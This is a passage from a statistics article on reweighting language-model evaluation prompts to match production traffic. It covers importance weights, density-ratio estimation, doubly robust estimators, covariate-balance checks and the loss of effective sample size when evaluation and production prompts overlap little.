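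Shimodaira's analysis also shows when weights are unnecessary. In large samples, unweighted fitting is best if the model being fitted has the right form, and weighting by the density ratio is best if it has the wrong one. Reporting a raw failure rate amounts to fitting a model that predicts the same failure rate for every prompt. That model has the right form only if the language model fails equally often on everyday, sensitive and adversarial prompts, in which case the mix of prompts doesn't affect the overall rate.

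### What the weights do to 1,000 prompts

Suppose the evaluation set contains 1,000 prompts and the model fails exactly as often as the table of rates predicts.

| Prompt type | Prompts | Weight | Total weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 100 | 8 | 800 | 1 | 8 |
| Sensitive | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial | 700 | 0.0286 | 20 | 70 | 2 |

The weighted failures add up to 15.4 and the weights to 1,000, which gives 1.54% again. In general, the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, not by the number of prompts:

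R̂ = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the self-normalised estimator. In the table, that sum equals the number of prompts, but the two usually differ when the evaluation prompts are a random draw or the weights are estimates. If a random draw had produced 120 everyday, 195 sensitive and 685 adversarial prompts, the weights would add up to 1,155. A model that failed on every prompt would then have an estimated failure rate of 115.5% if we divided by 1,000, and 100% if we divided by the sum. Self-normalising also cancels any constant factor by which the weights are wrong, such as all of them being twice as large as they should be. The estimate has a small bias, but it shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

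Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If the outcomes are independent and all have the same variance σ², the variance of R̂ for given weights is σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². An unweighted average of n outcomes has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the squared weights sum to 100 × 64 + 200 × 0.81 + 700 × 0.0008, or about 6,563, and 1,000² / 6,563 is about 152. The 1,000 evaluation prompts therefore estimate the production rate about as precisely as 152 prompts drawn from production would, and the 700 adversarial prompts contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

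The formula uses only the weights, so an analyst can calculate it before running the model, but it is approximate because outcomes don't vary equally at every weight. With 152 equally weighted prompts, a rate of 1.54% would have a standard error of 1.00 percentage points. The standard error calculated from the actual outcomes, √(Σ wᵢ²(Yᵢ − R̂)²) / Σ wᵢ, is 0.83 points. It is smaller because the heavily weighted everyday prompts rarely fail. But about nine tenths of the estimated variance comes from the single everyday failure, so this standard error is also unreliable. A random sample of 1,000 production prompts would have given a standard error of 0.39 points.

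### Getting the weights from a classifier

With three types of prompt, we can find the weights by counting. Counting doesn't work with embeddings, because hardly any two prompts have the same covariates. We can instead get the weights from the classifier that produces propensity scores for matching.

Suppose the pool contains n₀ evaluation prompts and n₁ production prompts. Near any x, we expect evaluation prompts in proportion to n₀p₀(x) and production prompts in proportion to n₁p₁(x), so the propensity score is

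e(x) = n₁p₁(x) / (n₁p₁(x) + n₀p₀(x)).

The odds e(x) / (1 − e(x)) are therefore n₁p₁(x) / (n₀p₀(x)). Multiplying by n₀ / n₁ removes the sizes of the two samples and leaves the weight:

w(x) = (e(x) / (1 − e(x))) × (n₀ / n₁)

With 10,000 evaluation prompts and 90,000 production prompts, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 and a weight of 9 × 10,000 / 90,000 = 1. Nine in ten prompts in the pool come from production, so prompts with a score of 0.9 make up the same share of each source. A score of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.11, and a score of 0.99 gives a weight of 11.

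The scores have to be well calibrated, which means that 99% of the prompts with a score of 0.99 come from production. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction under covariate shift, gives the same formula and warns that classifier-based weights are sensitive to calibration. The weights are most sensitive when scores are near 1. If the classifier reports 0.995 where the true probability is 0.99, the weight rises from 11 to 22. A classifier can rank prompts perfectly from least to most production-like and still give badly wrong weights, so checking its ranking accuracy is not enough.

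Logistic regression is a common choice of classifier. It models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the covariates. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), it gives the right density ratio when both populations belong to the same exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal. For example, if a covariate x is normally distributed with variance 1 in both sets, with mean 0 in evaluation and 1 in production, the true weight is exp(x − 1/2), whose logarithm is linear in x. The distributions of embedded prompts may not belong to the same exponential family.

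The same paper proves that classifier-based weights, suitably truncated, can estimate a mean in the shifted population to any desired accuracy. The number of samples in the guarantee grows with the eighth power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε multiplies the number by 256. This is an upper bound, and fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the guarantee offers little reassurance about an evaluation set of a few thousand prompts.

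### Other ways to get them

One alternative is to estimate p₁(x) and p₀(x) separately and divide. Huang and colleagues point out that a small error in the denominator can then produce a very large weight. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the evaluation set but is estimated at 0.05%, its weight is twice what it should be. Density estimation also gets harder with every added covariate. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues simulated samples with 1 to 20 covariates and found that this method's error rose sharply as the number of covariates increased. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls separate estimation the naive approach and describes several methods that estimate the ratio directly.

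Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, looks for weights that make the evaluation set's average features equal to production's. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, defines a long and possibly infinite list of features Φ(x) for each prompt. The method chooses weights β to minimise

‖(1/n₀) Σ βᵢΦ(xᵢ) − (1/n₁) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖²,

where xᵢ are the evaluation prompts and x′ⱼ the production prompts. No weight may be negative or exceed a maximum B, and the weights must average about 1. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, only the true ratio makes the averages equal. With limited data, the guaranteed closeness of the two averages depends on B²/n₀, so if the largest weight rises from 8 to 80, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many evaluation prompts.

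Sugiyama and colleagues point out that kernel mean matching gives weights only for the evaluation prompts it was fitted to, so an analyst cannot test its settings on held-out prompts. Their method, KLIEP (Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure), fits a function ŵ(x) that gives a weight for any prompt. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, from the production density p₁(x) to the reweighted evaluation density ŵ(x)p₀(x). To do this, it makes the average of log ŵ(x) over production prompts as large as possible while keeping the average weight over evaluation prompts at 1. The analyst can then choose the settings that score best on held-out production prompts, which are usually plentiful.

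Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, minimise the squared difference between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the evaluation distribution. The true weights are unknown, but after expanding the square we need only two averages that we can calculate:

½ E(ŵ(X)² | S = 0) − E(ŵ(X) | S = 1)

The remaining term doesn't depend on ŵ. Their fast version, uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting), solves a set of linear equations without requiring the coefficients of ŵ to be non-negative, then sets any negative ones to zero. In their simulations it was about as accurate as logistic regression and 5 to 10 times faster once they included the time spent choosing settings.

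Reweighting with a poor method can give worse results than not reweighting. Sugiyama and colleagues trained prediction models on nine benchmark data sets after making the training and test inputs differ. Relative to an average test error of 1.00 for unweighted training, weights from KLIEP reduced the error to 0.94, but weights from logistic regression raised it to 1.06. Kernel mean matching gave errors between 0.98 and 1.20, depending on a single setting. The errors also varied widely from run to run. These data sets had between 7 and 21 covariates, far fewer than a text embedding has, so the methods may rank differently on prompts.

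Entropy balancing, introduced by Hainmueller (2012) in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, starts with a list of conditions that the weighted sample must meet, such as having the same average prompt length, variance of length and share of each language as production. Among all sets of weights that meet these conditions exactly, the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which is the closest to equal weights. It doesn't try to recover the density ratio, but if the conditions are the production shares of the three prompt types, it returns the familiar weights of 8, 0.9 and 0.03. Hainmueller and Xu (2013), in *ebalance*, mention reweighting a survey sample to known characteristics of a target population, which is very close to what an evaluator wants.

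The analyst has to choose the right conditions, however. Suppose half of production prompts have 50 words and half have 950, while every evaluation prompt has 500. Both averages are 500, so requiring the average lengths to match leaves the weights equal, even though the evaluation set contains no short or long prompts. When evaluators draw prompts from traffic with known probabilities, they can calculate the weights without any of these methods.

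### Adding a model of the outcome

An analyst can also estimate the reweighted rate by using the evaluation results to train an outcome model m(x), which predicts the failure rate for prompts with covariates x, and then averaging its predictions over production prompts. This method needs no weights, but it depends entirely on the outcome model being right.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches:

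R̂_DR = (1/n₁) Σ m(x′ⱼ) + (1/n₀) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ))

The part before the plus sign is the average prediction for production prompts. The part after it corrects that average by weighting the residuals on the evaluation prompts, where the true outcomes are known, to estimate how far off the predictions would be on production's mix of prompts.

The estimator has the right expected value, Σ p₁(x) r₀(x), if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. If the outcome model is correct, m(x) = r₀(x), so the residuals average zero at every x. The correction then has an expected value of zero whatever the weights, and the average prediction is already right. If the weights are correct instead, the correction has an expected value of Σ p₁(x) r₀(x) − Σ p₁(x) m(x). Adding this to the average prediction, Σ p₁(x) m(x), gives Σ p₁(x) r₀(x).

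The worked example shows both cases. The incorrect outcome model predicts a 2% failure rate for every prompt, and the incorrect weighting gives everyday prompts a weight of 6 instead of 8.

| Outcome model | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.54% | 0 | 1.54% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 2.00% | −0.46 | 1.54% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 1.54% | 0 | 1.54% |
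| Incorrect | Incorrect | 2.00% | −0.26 | 1.74% |

For any fixed outcome model and weights, the bias is

Σ p₀(x) (ŵ(x) − w(x)) (r₀(x) − m(x)).

Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the outcome model, so the term is zero if either error is zero. When both errors are small, their product is even smaller. In the bottom row of the table, the weight is too low by 2 and the prediction is too high by 1 point for a type that makes up a tenth of the evaluation set. The bias is 0.1 × (−2) × (−1) = 0.2 points.

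Complicated models of text learn slowly, but *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) shows that confidence intervals remain valid in large samples if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. For example, each error can shrink just faster than n to the power −1/4. At n = 10,000, that rate is 0.1, while 1/√n is 0.01, so the requirement on each error is much looser than the requirement on their product. The paper also uses cross-fitting, which splits the evaluation data into parts and calculates the residuals in each part with models trained on the others. Otherwise, a flexible outcome model could memorise the outcomes, which would leave residuals near zero and make its predictions look better than they are.

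Double robustness doesn't make up for scarce data. Even if the outcome model correctly predicts a 1% failure rate for everyday requests, the one everyday failure leaves a residual of 0.99, which the estimator multiplies by 8, so the estimate is almost as noisy as with weighting alone. An outcome model improves precision much more when the outcome is a graded score that it can predict closely.

Combining the weights with an outcome model doesn't correct for hidden confounding either. The weights depend only on the measured covariates, and the outcome model learns only how often evaluation prompts with those covariates fail, so neither contains any information about unrecorded messiness. If that messiness would have made real everyday requests fail at 1.5% in the test too, the overall failure rate for production requests in the test would be 1.94%, but the estimate would still be 1.54%, even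 with perfect weights and a perfect model of r₀(x).

### Two uses on language models

Two papers from 2025 apply these estimators to evaluations of language models. The first predicts scores on one public benchmark from scores on another, and the second uses public conversation data with simulated sampling bias. Neither reweights evaluation prompts to match a laboratory's private traffic.

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well a model would write code for a new set of prompts before anyone had written tests for them. They used BigCodeBench, with 1,140 prompts, and a combined set of HumanEval and seven EvoEval benchmarks, with 992. They embedded every prompt, trained a separate neural network on each set to estimate a prompt's probability under that set's distribution, and weighted each prompt by the ratio of the two estimates.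 They capped the largest tenth of the weights, which steadies the estimate but introduces bias. They then used each set to predict scores on the other.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the ratio. Its main formulas divide the probability under the new benchmark by the probability under the old one, which agrees with the weighting identity. But the description of the step that computes the weights and one line of a proof invert the ratio. In the worked example, the inverted ratio would give everyday prompts a weight of 0.125 and adversarial prompts a weight of 35, which would change the self-normalised estimate from 1.54% to 9.9%.

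Shi and colleagues tested four CodeLlama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The main outcome was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. On a scale from 0 to 100, the eight predictions were off by 0.3 to 1.9 points, with an average error of 1.1. For the smallest model, they also predicted the share of problems it solved on the first attempt, with errors of 2.2 and 2.1 points.

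These errors are small, but the scores on the two sets may have been close to begin with. Shi and colleagues don't report the error from using the old benchmark's unweighted average, though results from some of their comparison methods suggest what it might be. With linear regression, the errors for the four models were −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and 0.9 points in one direction, and the same with opposite signs in the other. Always predicting the source set's own average would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the unweighted averages differed by only about 1.7 points on average, and reweighting reduced the error to 1.1. For the smallest and largest models, reweighting would have been worse than using the unweighted average.

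The result also depends on settings that Shi and colleagues compared on the same two sets, so a new pair of benchmarks would be a fairer test. Some other choices of cap and network settings gave errors of about 5 points, and one error reached 17 points when they cut both sets to 100 prompts.

Guerdan and colleagues studied human ratings of model responses. The people and conversations in a rating study may differ from those the system meets after release, and some raters drop out, so the average rating can be misleading. Their doubly robust estimator uses weights to correct for both problems. Its outcome model predicts human ratings partly from the ratings of a language model told to answer as a person with particular characteristics.

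They tested the method on data for which they could calculate the right answer. From PRISM, a collection of real conversations with language models, they used conversations on controversial topics as the source and unguided conversations as the target. GPT-5 rated helpfulness from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. From DICES, a safety data set with real human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4, they used conversations with one type of harm as the source and conversations with several types as the target. They reduced the text embeddings to 15 coordinates, varied the amount of sampling bias and ran 40 trials per setting. A correct 95% confidence interval should contain the true average in 95% of trials.

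| Estimator | Average error, PRISM | Coverage, PRISM | Average error, DICES | Coverage, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights in two steps | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights in one step | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no adjustment on both data sets, and on PRISM its error was a quarter of the scale. This may be partly because the estimator divides by the number of ratings instead of the sum of the weights. If the estimated weights averaged 0.7, a true mean of 80 would be estimated as 56. The doubly robust estimators are much less exposed to this error because they apply the weights to residuals, which are small and centred near zero when the outcome model is good.

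The method of estimating the weights also affected coverage. The two-step method estimates the density ratio and the probability that a rater finishes, then divides the first by the second. The one-step method fits the combined weight directly by minimising a squared-error criterion. When no raters drop out, this criterion is the same as the one Kanamori and colleagues minimise, apart from a factor of two. On DICES, switching from the two-step to the one-step method raised coverage from 32% to 86%, still short of 95%.

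Like the weighting identity, the method assumes that the average rating for given covariates is the same in the source and the target. Guerdan and colleagues state this assumption and leave relaxing it to future work. The assumption is easier to accept in these experiments than for production traffic, because the source and target conversations come from the same data collections and the CodeLlama models were given both coding benchmarks as tests. Neither paper compares a model in a test with the same model in real use, so neither could have revealed a context effect.

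## How can one check that the two groups have become comparable?

The propensity scores and weights are only estimates, so an analyst checks whether the adjustment worked by comparing the covariates themselves. Covariate balance means that the covariates have similar distributions in the two groups after matching or weighting.

### Means and spreads

The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two group means in standard deviations:

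d = (x̄₀ − x̄₁) / √((s₀² + s₁²) / 2)

Here x̄₀ and x̄₁ are the covariate's means in the evaluation set and in production, and s₀² and s₁² are the corresponding variances. Suppose evaluation prompts average 400 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), production prompts average 250, and the pooled standard deviation in the denominator is 300. Then d = 150 / 300 = 0.5. After weighting, the evaluation prompts average 270 tokens, and d falls to 20 / 300, or about 0.07.

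This calculation keeps the standard deviation from before the adjustment, as *Applied comparison of large‐scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* does, so d changes only when the means change. *Comparative effectiveness of ertapenem versus other empirical antibiotics in elderly patients* divides by the weighted standard deviation instead. If weighting had shrunk the pooled standard deviation to 150, the same 20-token difference would give a d of 0.13.

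For a yes-or-no covariate, each group's mean is a share p, and its variance is p(1 − p). If attempts to extract harmful content make up 2% of production and 0.5% of the weighted evaluation set, d is −0.015 / 0.11, or about −0.14. *Performance of modeling and balancing approach methods when using weights* uses the plain difference in shares for such covariates, which is only 0.015 here. The standardised version is safer for prompts, because a rare kind of request can account for many of the failures.

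Many researchers accept a covariate as balanced when d is between −0.1 and 0.1. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, notes that there is no clear consensus on this threshold and that it should probably depend on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings about Causal Inference*, argue that no threshold is always safe. In the worked example, a difference of 20 tokens remains between the groups, although d is only 0.07. If the model's failure rate rises by one percentage point for every 100 tokens, this difference shifts the comparison by 0.2 points, nearly half of the 0.44-point context effect.

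Imai and his co-authors therefore recommend reducing imbalance as far as possible without giving up too much precision. Austin objects that some imbalance would remain by chance even with the true propensity score. With n independent prompts in each group and no real difference, d has a standard deviation of about √(2/n), so d falls between −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of samples when each group has 100 prompts. For a weighted set, the effective sample size is a rough substitute for n. In the worked example, the weighted set has an effective sample size of 152 and the traffic sample is very large, so the range is about ±0.16. A d of 0.12 in that example is not evidence that the weights are wrong, but the imbalance can still distort the estimate, so it is worth correcting with an outcome model.

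Two groups can also have equal means but different spreads. In the earlier example, where production prompts had either 50 or 950 words and every evaluation prompt had 500, d is 0. The variance ratio, s₀² / s₁², should be close to 1, but here it is 0. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments* accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, a range it credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. R-universe's *Assessing Balance*, a guide to matching software, also describes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This compares the share of each group that lies at or below a given value, and takes the largest difference across all values. In the example, it is 0.5.

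Austin's data show why the extra checks are useful. He formed 2,430 pairs of heart attack patients, each with one patient who had been prescribed a statin and one who had not. No covariate had a standardised difference above 0.03. Yet six of the eleven continuous covariates had variance ratios outside 0.92 to 1.08, roughly the range expected by chance, and the lowest was 0.77. When he modelled six covariates as curves instead of straight lines in the score model, ten of the eleven ratios were between 0.93 and 1.03.

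### Why a p-value is a poor test of balance

Finding no significant differences in t-tests on each covariate is weak evidence that the groups are balanced. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical articles and found that about a fifth reported no balance check, and that hypothesis tests were the most common check among the rest.

The problem with a t-test is that its result depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the difference. For two groups of n prompts with similar variances, t is roughly d√(n/2), where d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and values beyond about 2 count as significant. A difference of d = 0.07 is therefore not significant with 1,000 prompts per group (t = 1.6) but is significant with 10,000 (t = 4.9). A difference of 0.5, which is clearly too large to count as balanced, is not significant with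 25 prompts per group (t = 1.8).

Matching discards data, so it can make a significant difference insignificant without making the groups more comparable. Imai and his co-authors showed this with mathematics scores for 428 students at a school with a reform programme and 434 at a comparison school. They deleted comparison students at random, which on average cannot make the schools more alike. As they deleted more students, the t-statistic fell from 3.7 to 1.6, while the average difference in means did not change.

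They also point out that a hypothesis test concerns a wider population that the data came from. Bias in the comparison comes from differences between the particular prompts in the two groups, which the analyst can measure directly.

### Why embedding coordinates say little

An analyst who matched on a 1,000-coordinate embedding could calculate d for every coordinate, but the results would be hard to interpret because a single coordinate usually has no plain meaning. The differences partly depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating all the embeddings together changes each prompt's coordinates but not the distances between prompts.

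Small differences can also add up. If all 1,000 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standardised difference of 0.05, every one is below the 0.1 threshold. But the group means differ by 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6 standard deviations, along the direction that combines them. With normally distributed coordinates, a classifier could use that direction to reach an AUROC of 0.87. The threshold can also produce false alarms. With 500 prompts per group and no real difference, about 110 of the 1,000 coordinates would exceed 0.1 by chance.

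The two groups can match perfectly on each covariate separately and still differ in how the covariates combine. For example, an evaluation set could be half English coding questions and half Spanish medical queries, while production traffic is half English medical queries and half Spanish coding questions. Both are 50% English and 50% coding, with identical variances, but they have no kind of prompt in common.

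Austin simulated a milder case in which two covariates and their product all affected both treatment and outcome, while the treatment had no effect. He left the product out of the score model. After matching, the standardised difference was 0.04 for each covariate and 0.45 for their product, and the estimated effect was 0.35 instead of zero. Adding the product to the model reduced the estimate to 0.02. An analyst can check every pairwise product this way when the covariates are few and readable, but a 1,000-coordinate embedding has about half a million such products.

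### Attributes that people can read

A more informative check uses attributes that the analyst deliberately left out of the score model. People, or a language model whose labels people have spot-checked, can label each prompt for attributes such as whether it contains code, has spelling mistakes, mentions a deadline or asks for several things at once. The labeller should not see where the prompt came from or how the model responded. If these attributes are about equally common in both groups after matching on embeddings, the embeddings probably captured them. *Applied comparison of large-scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* also checked balance on covariates it had not used for matching.

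If an attribute is unbalanced, the natural remedy is to add it to the score model. Its balance is then no longer independent evidence that the groups are comparable, so the analyst needs other attributes for the next check.

Some imbalances don't need to be fixed. For example, the two groups can differ in log timestamp, because the model never receives it. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* notes that with very many covariates, it is unclear which ones an analyst should check. Only attributes that could plausibly change the failure rate are worth labelling.

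### Comparing whole distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) reduces the difference between two distributions to one number. Like kernel mean matching, it uses a kernel k to measure how similar two prompts are. If u and u′ are random production prompts and v and v′ are random evaluation prompts, then, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) sets out,

MMD² = E k(u, u′) + E k(v, v′) − 2 E k(u, v).

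The formula adds the two groups' average within-group similarities and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. After weighting, averages over evaluation prompts become weighted averages.

In the worked example with three prompt types, let k be 1 for two prompts of the same type and 0 otherwise. Two random production prompts match in type with probability 0.67, two random evaluation prompts with probability 0.54, and a random production prompt and a random evaluation prompt with probability 0.13, so MMD² is 0.67 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.95. With the correct weights, all three probabilities become 0.67 and MMD² is 0.

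A common kernel for embeddings is the Gaussian, which declines smoothly as two prompts get further apart. It is a characteristic kernel, meaning that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. MMD with this kernel therefore responds to joint differences, such as the one between English coding questions and English medical queries, provided that the embedding captures them. The analyst also has to choose how fast similarity declines with distance, usually by setting the scale to the median distance between all pairs of prompts.

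*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest gap between the two groups' averages of a function f, where f comes from a set determined by the kernel and has size at most 1. If the failure rate r₀(x) is in that set and has size B, the remaining imbalance can bias the reweighted rate by at most B × MMD. B is unknown, but for any given B, a smaller MMD lowers the maximum bias.

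MMD has no natural threshold like 0.1. An analyst can compare the MMD between the weighted evaluation set and production with the MMDs between pairs of random production samples about as large as the effective sample size. The standard MMD test has the same weakness as the t-test. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), it rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions when the estimate exceeds a critical value, and with few prompts the estimate may stay below that value even if the difference is large. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, and the analyst concludes that they are similar only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

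Kernel mean matching chooses its weights by minimising MMD, so a low MMD with the same kernel on the same prompts shows that the minimisation worked but is little evidence that the two groups are comparable. Checking that requires a different kernel or a new sample of traffic.

### Training a new classifier to tell the groups apart

In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst pools the weighted evaluation prompts with production prompts, trains a new classifier on part of the pool to predict which group each prompt came from, and measures its performance on the rest. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), performance better than chance implies that the groups do not come from the same population. *Machine learning for improving high-dimensional proxy confounder adjustment* describes a simulation study by Franklin and colleagues that compared several balance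 measures. A retrained classifier's AUC was one of two measures that were consistently and strongly associated with bias in the estimated effect.

The AUC of the original score model doesn't show whether the groups have become comparable, because it measures how different they were before the adjustment. It also doesn't reveal a bad score model. In Austin's simulation, the AUC was 0.81 when he omitted the product of the covariates from the model and 0.83 when he included it.

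AUC is also a better measure here than accuracy. If 90% of the pool comes from production, a classifier that always answers "production" is right 90% of the time, even though it cannot tell the two groups apart. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) handles unequal groups by adjusting the classifier's cut-off, whereas AUC needs no cut-off.

The weights must be used both to train the classifier and to compute its AUC. If matching reused evaluation prompts, all copies of a prompt must be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can memorise a prompt in training and identify it in the test set, which makes balanced groups look different.

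Holding out data leaves fewer prompts for training the classifier and even fewer for computing the AUC. If half of the worked example's effective sample of 152 is held out and production prompts are plentiful, an AUC between about 0.43 and 0.57 is compatible with perfect balance. *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* therefore bases the cut-off on the size of the study and the number of covariates instead of using one value for every study.

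An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier, with these features, could not distinguish the two groups. In the example with two languages and two subjects, a logistic regression on language and subject has an AUC of 0.5, because neither feature alone predicts which group a prompt came from. A decision tree that can combine the features separates the groups perfectly. An analyst should therefore try several kinds of classifier, including one that uses the original text, since an embedding may omit the detail that distinguishes the groups.

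AUC can also fail to reveal an imbalance in a rare kind of prompt. If 2% of production prompts and 0.5% of weighted evaluation prompts try to extract harmful content, a classifier that uses this attribute to tell the two groups apart has an AUC of only 0.51, even if it identifies every such prompt correctly. If the model fails on 10% of these prompts and on 1% of all others, the imbalance lowers the reweighted failure rate by 0.14 percentage points. The standardised difference for this attribute, −0.14, would have revealed the imbalance.

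A high AUC may come from a harmless difference between the groups, so the next step is to find out what the classifier used to separate them. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds its test on the classifier's odds, which equal the ratio of the two densities times a known constant. After successful weighting, these odds should be about the same for every prompt. Reading the prompts with the most extreme odds shows which kinds are still too common or too rare.

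### What a company found when it sampled its own traffic

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, needed a benchmark that resembled production. Their company, T-Tech, runs language models for more than 200 internal applications. They compared ways of choosing a small set of prompts from about 100,000 monthly queries. They measured diversity as the average distance between selected prompts, based on the words they contain. They measured representativeness with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions with their average and is 0 when they are identical. They calculated it for four covariates: the model queried, prompt length, the service that sent the query, and task type.

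| Measure | Random sampling | Greedy max-min | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the selected prompts | 0.653 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Distance from production in service | 0.001 | 0.683 | 0.281 |
| Distance from production in queried model | 0.001 | 0.403 | 0.122 |
| Distance from production in prompt length | 0.083 | 0.295 | 0.098 |
| Distance from production in task type | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

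Making a sample more diverse makes it less representative, because most of the traffic comes from templates, where software repeatedly sends the same text with different names or numbers filled in. Random sampling reproduces the traffic closely, including its near-duplicates. Greedy max-min selection, which repeatedly adds the query least similar to those already chosen, over-represented rare queries and badly distorted the mix of services.

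The template-based method groups queries that share a template, picks varied examples within each group, and gives each template a number of places proportional to the square root of its frequency. Tsymboi and colleagues call it the only method that improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness, but their figures don't quite support this, because its service distance of 0.281, though far better than 0.683, is far worse than random sampling's 0.001.

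Weighting the selected prompts could restore the original mix of templates, which is much of what the method loses. A template with 10,000 queries is 100 times as common as one with 100 but gets only ten times as many places, so each of its selected prompts should count ten times as much. The weights would somewhat reduce the effective sample size, and they would not correct the choice of unusual examples within a template.

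The four distances also treat each covariate separately, so a sample could match on length and on service but have the wrong lengths for each service. A language model assigned the task types, and its labels agreed with the annotators' consensus on 90.6% to 99.6% of requests, depending on the type. The traffic also changes over time. Information extraction grew from 7.7% to 10.7% of requests between two separate batches, so matching any single month very closely is less valuable than it looks.

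### An order of work

The analyst should settle the many choices in a balance check, like those in matching, before looking at any failures. Austin, following Rubin, recommends separating the design of a study from the analysis of its outcomes, as in a randomised experiment. For prompts, this means writing down the covariates, the readable attributes, the kernel, the classifiers and the thresholds before anyone joins the failure labels to the data. The thresholds can be stricter than 0.1 for covariates that probably affect failure strongly, such as difficulty.

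The analyst then fits the score model, matches or weights the prompts, checks balance, and revises the score model as often as necessary, still without looking at the language model's failures. Each revision makes the held-out data a less independent check, because a score model tuned until one classifier can't distinguish the two groups may leave differences that another classifier would detect. It helps to set aside a batch of prompts for a single check at the end.

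The analyst looks at the failure rates only after checking balance, and then uses an outcome model to adjust for the differences that remain. The published result should list every covariate's balance before and after the adjustment, including those that missed their thresholds. If exam format still has a standardised difference of 0.4, readers need to know, because they may be able to judge better than the analyst how much exam format matters.

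## What happens when few evaluation prompts resemble production prompts?

Some imbalances remain however often the analyst revises the score model. If production is full of long, rambling conversations and the evaluation set has almost none, a few evaluation prompts must represent a large part of the traffic. The estimate can then be nearly useless, even though overlap may hold in principle because such prompts could have appeared in the evaluation set.

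### How quickly the weights collapse

Many small differences between evaluation and production prompts are enough to leave few evaluation prompts that resemble production prompts. Suppose an analyst measures d independent features of each prompt, and each feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in evaluation and 0.5 in production. The two sets overlap heavily on any one feature.

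For a single feature with value x, the importance weight is exp(0.5x − 0.125). Over evaluation prompts, the weight averages 1 and its square averages exp(0.25). Because the features are independent, their weights multiply, so with d features the average squared weight is exp(0.25d). In a large sample, the effective sample size is about n divided by this average, which gives

n_eff / n ≈ exp(−0.25d).

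The best possible classifier for telling the two sets apart adds up the features. Its AUC is Φ(√(d/8)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Number of features | Effective prompts out of 10,000 | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,788 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2,865 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 821 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 67 | 0.94 |
| 40 | under 1 | 0.99 |

With 20 features, half of production prompts have a weight above 12, but only 1.3% of evaluation prompts do. So about 127 of the 10,000 evaluation prompts must represent half of production traffic.

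An analyst with a real sample of 10,000 would usually calculate an effective sample size above 100, which is too high. Most of the average squared weight comes from prompts with enormous weights, which are so rare that most samples contain none.

Prompt features are neither independent nor normal, and correlated features add less separate information. But differences much smaller than half a standard deviation can have the same effect when there are many features. The earlier example of 1,000 uncorrelated embedding coordinates, each differing by 0.05 standard deviations, gives the same figures as the row for ten features.

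### How many prompts would be enough

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that reweighting needs roughly exp(D) evaluation prompts, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the evaluation distribution from the production distribution. D equals the average logarithm of the weight among production prompts. In the normal example with d features, D is 0.125d, so exp(D) is about 12 with 20 features and about 268,000 with 100.

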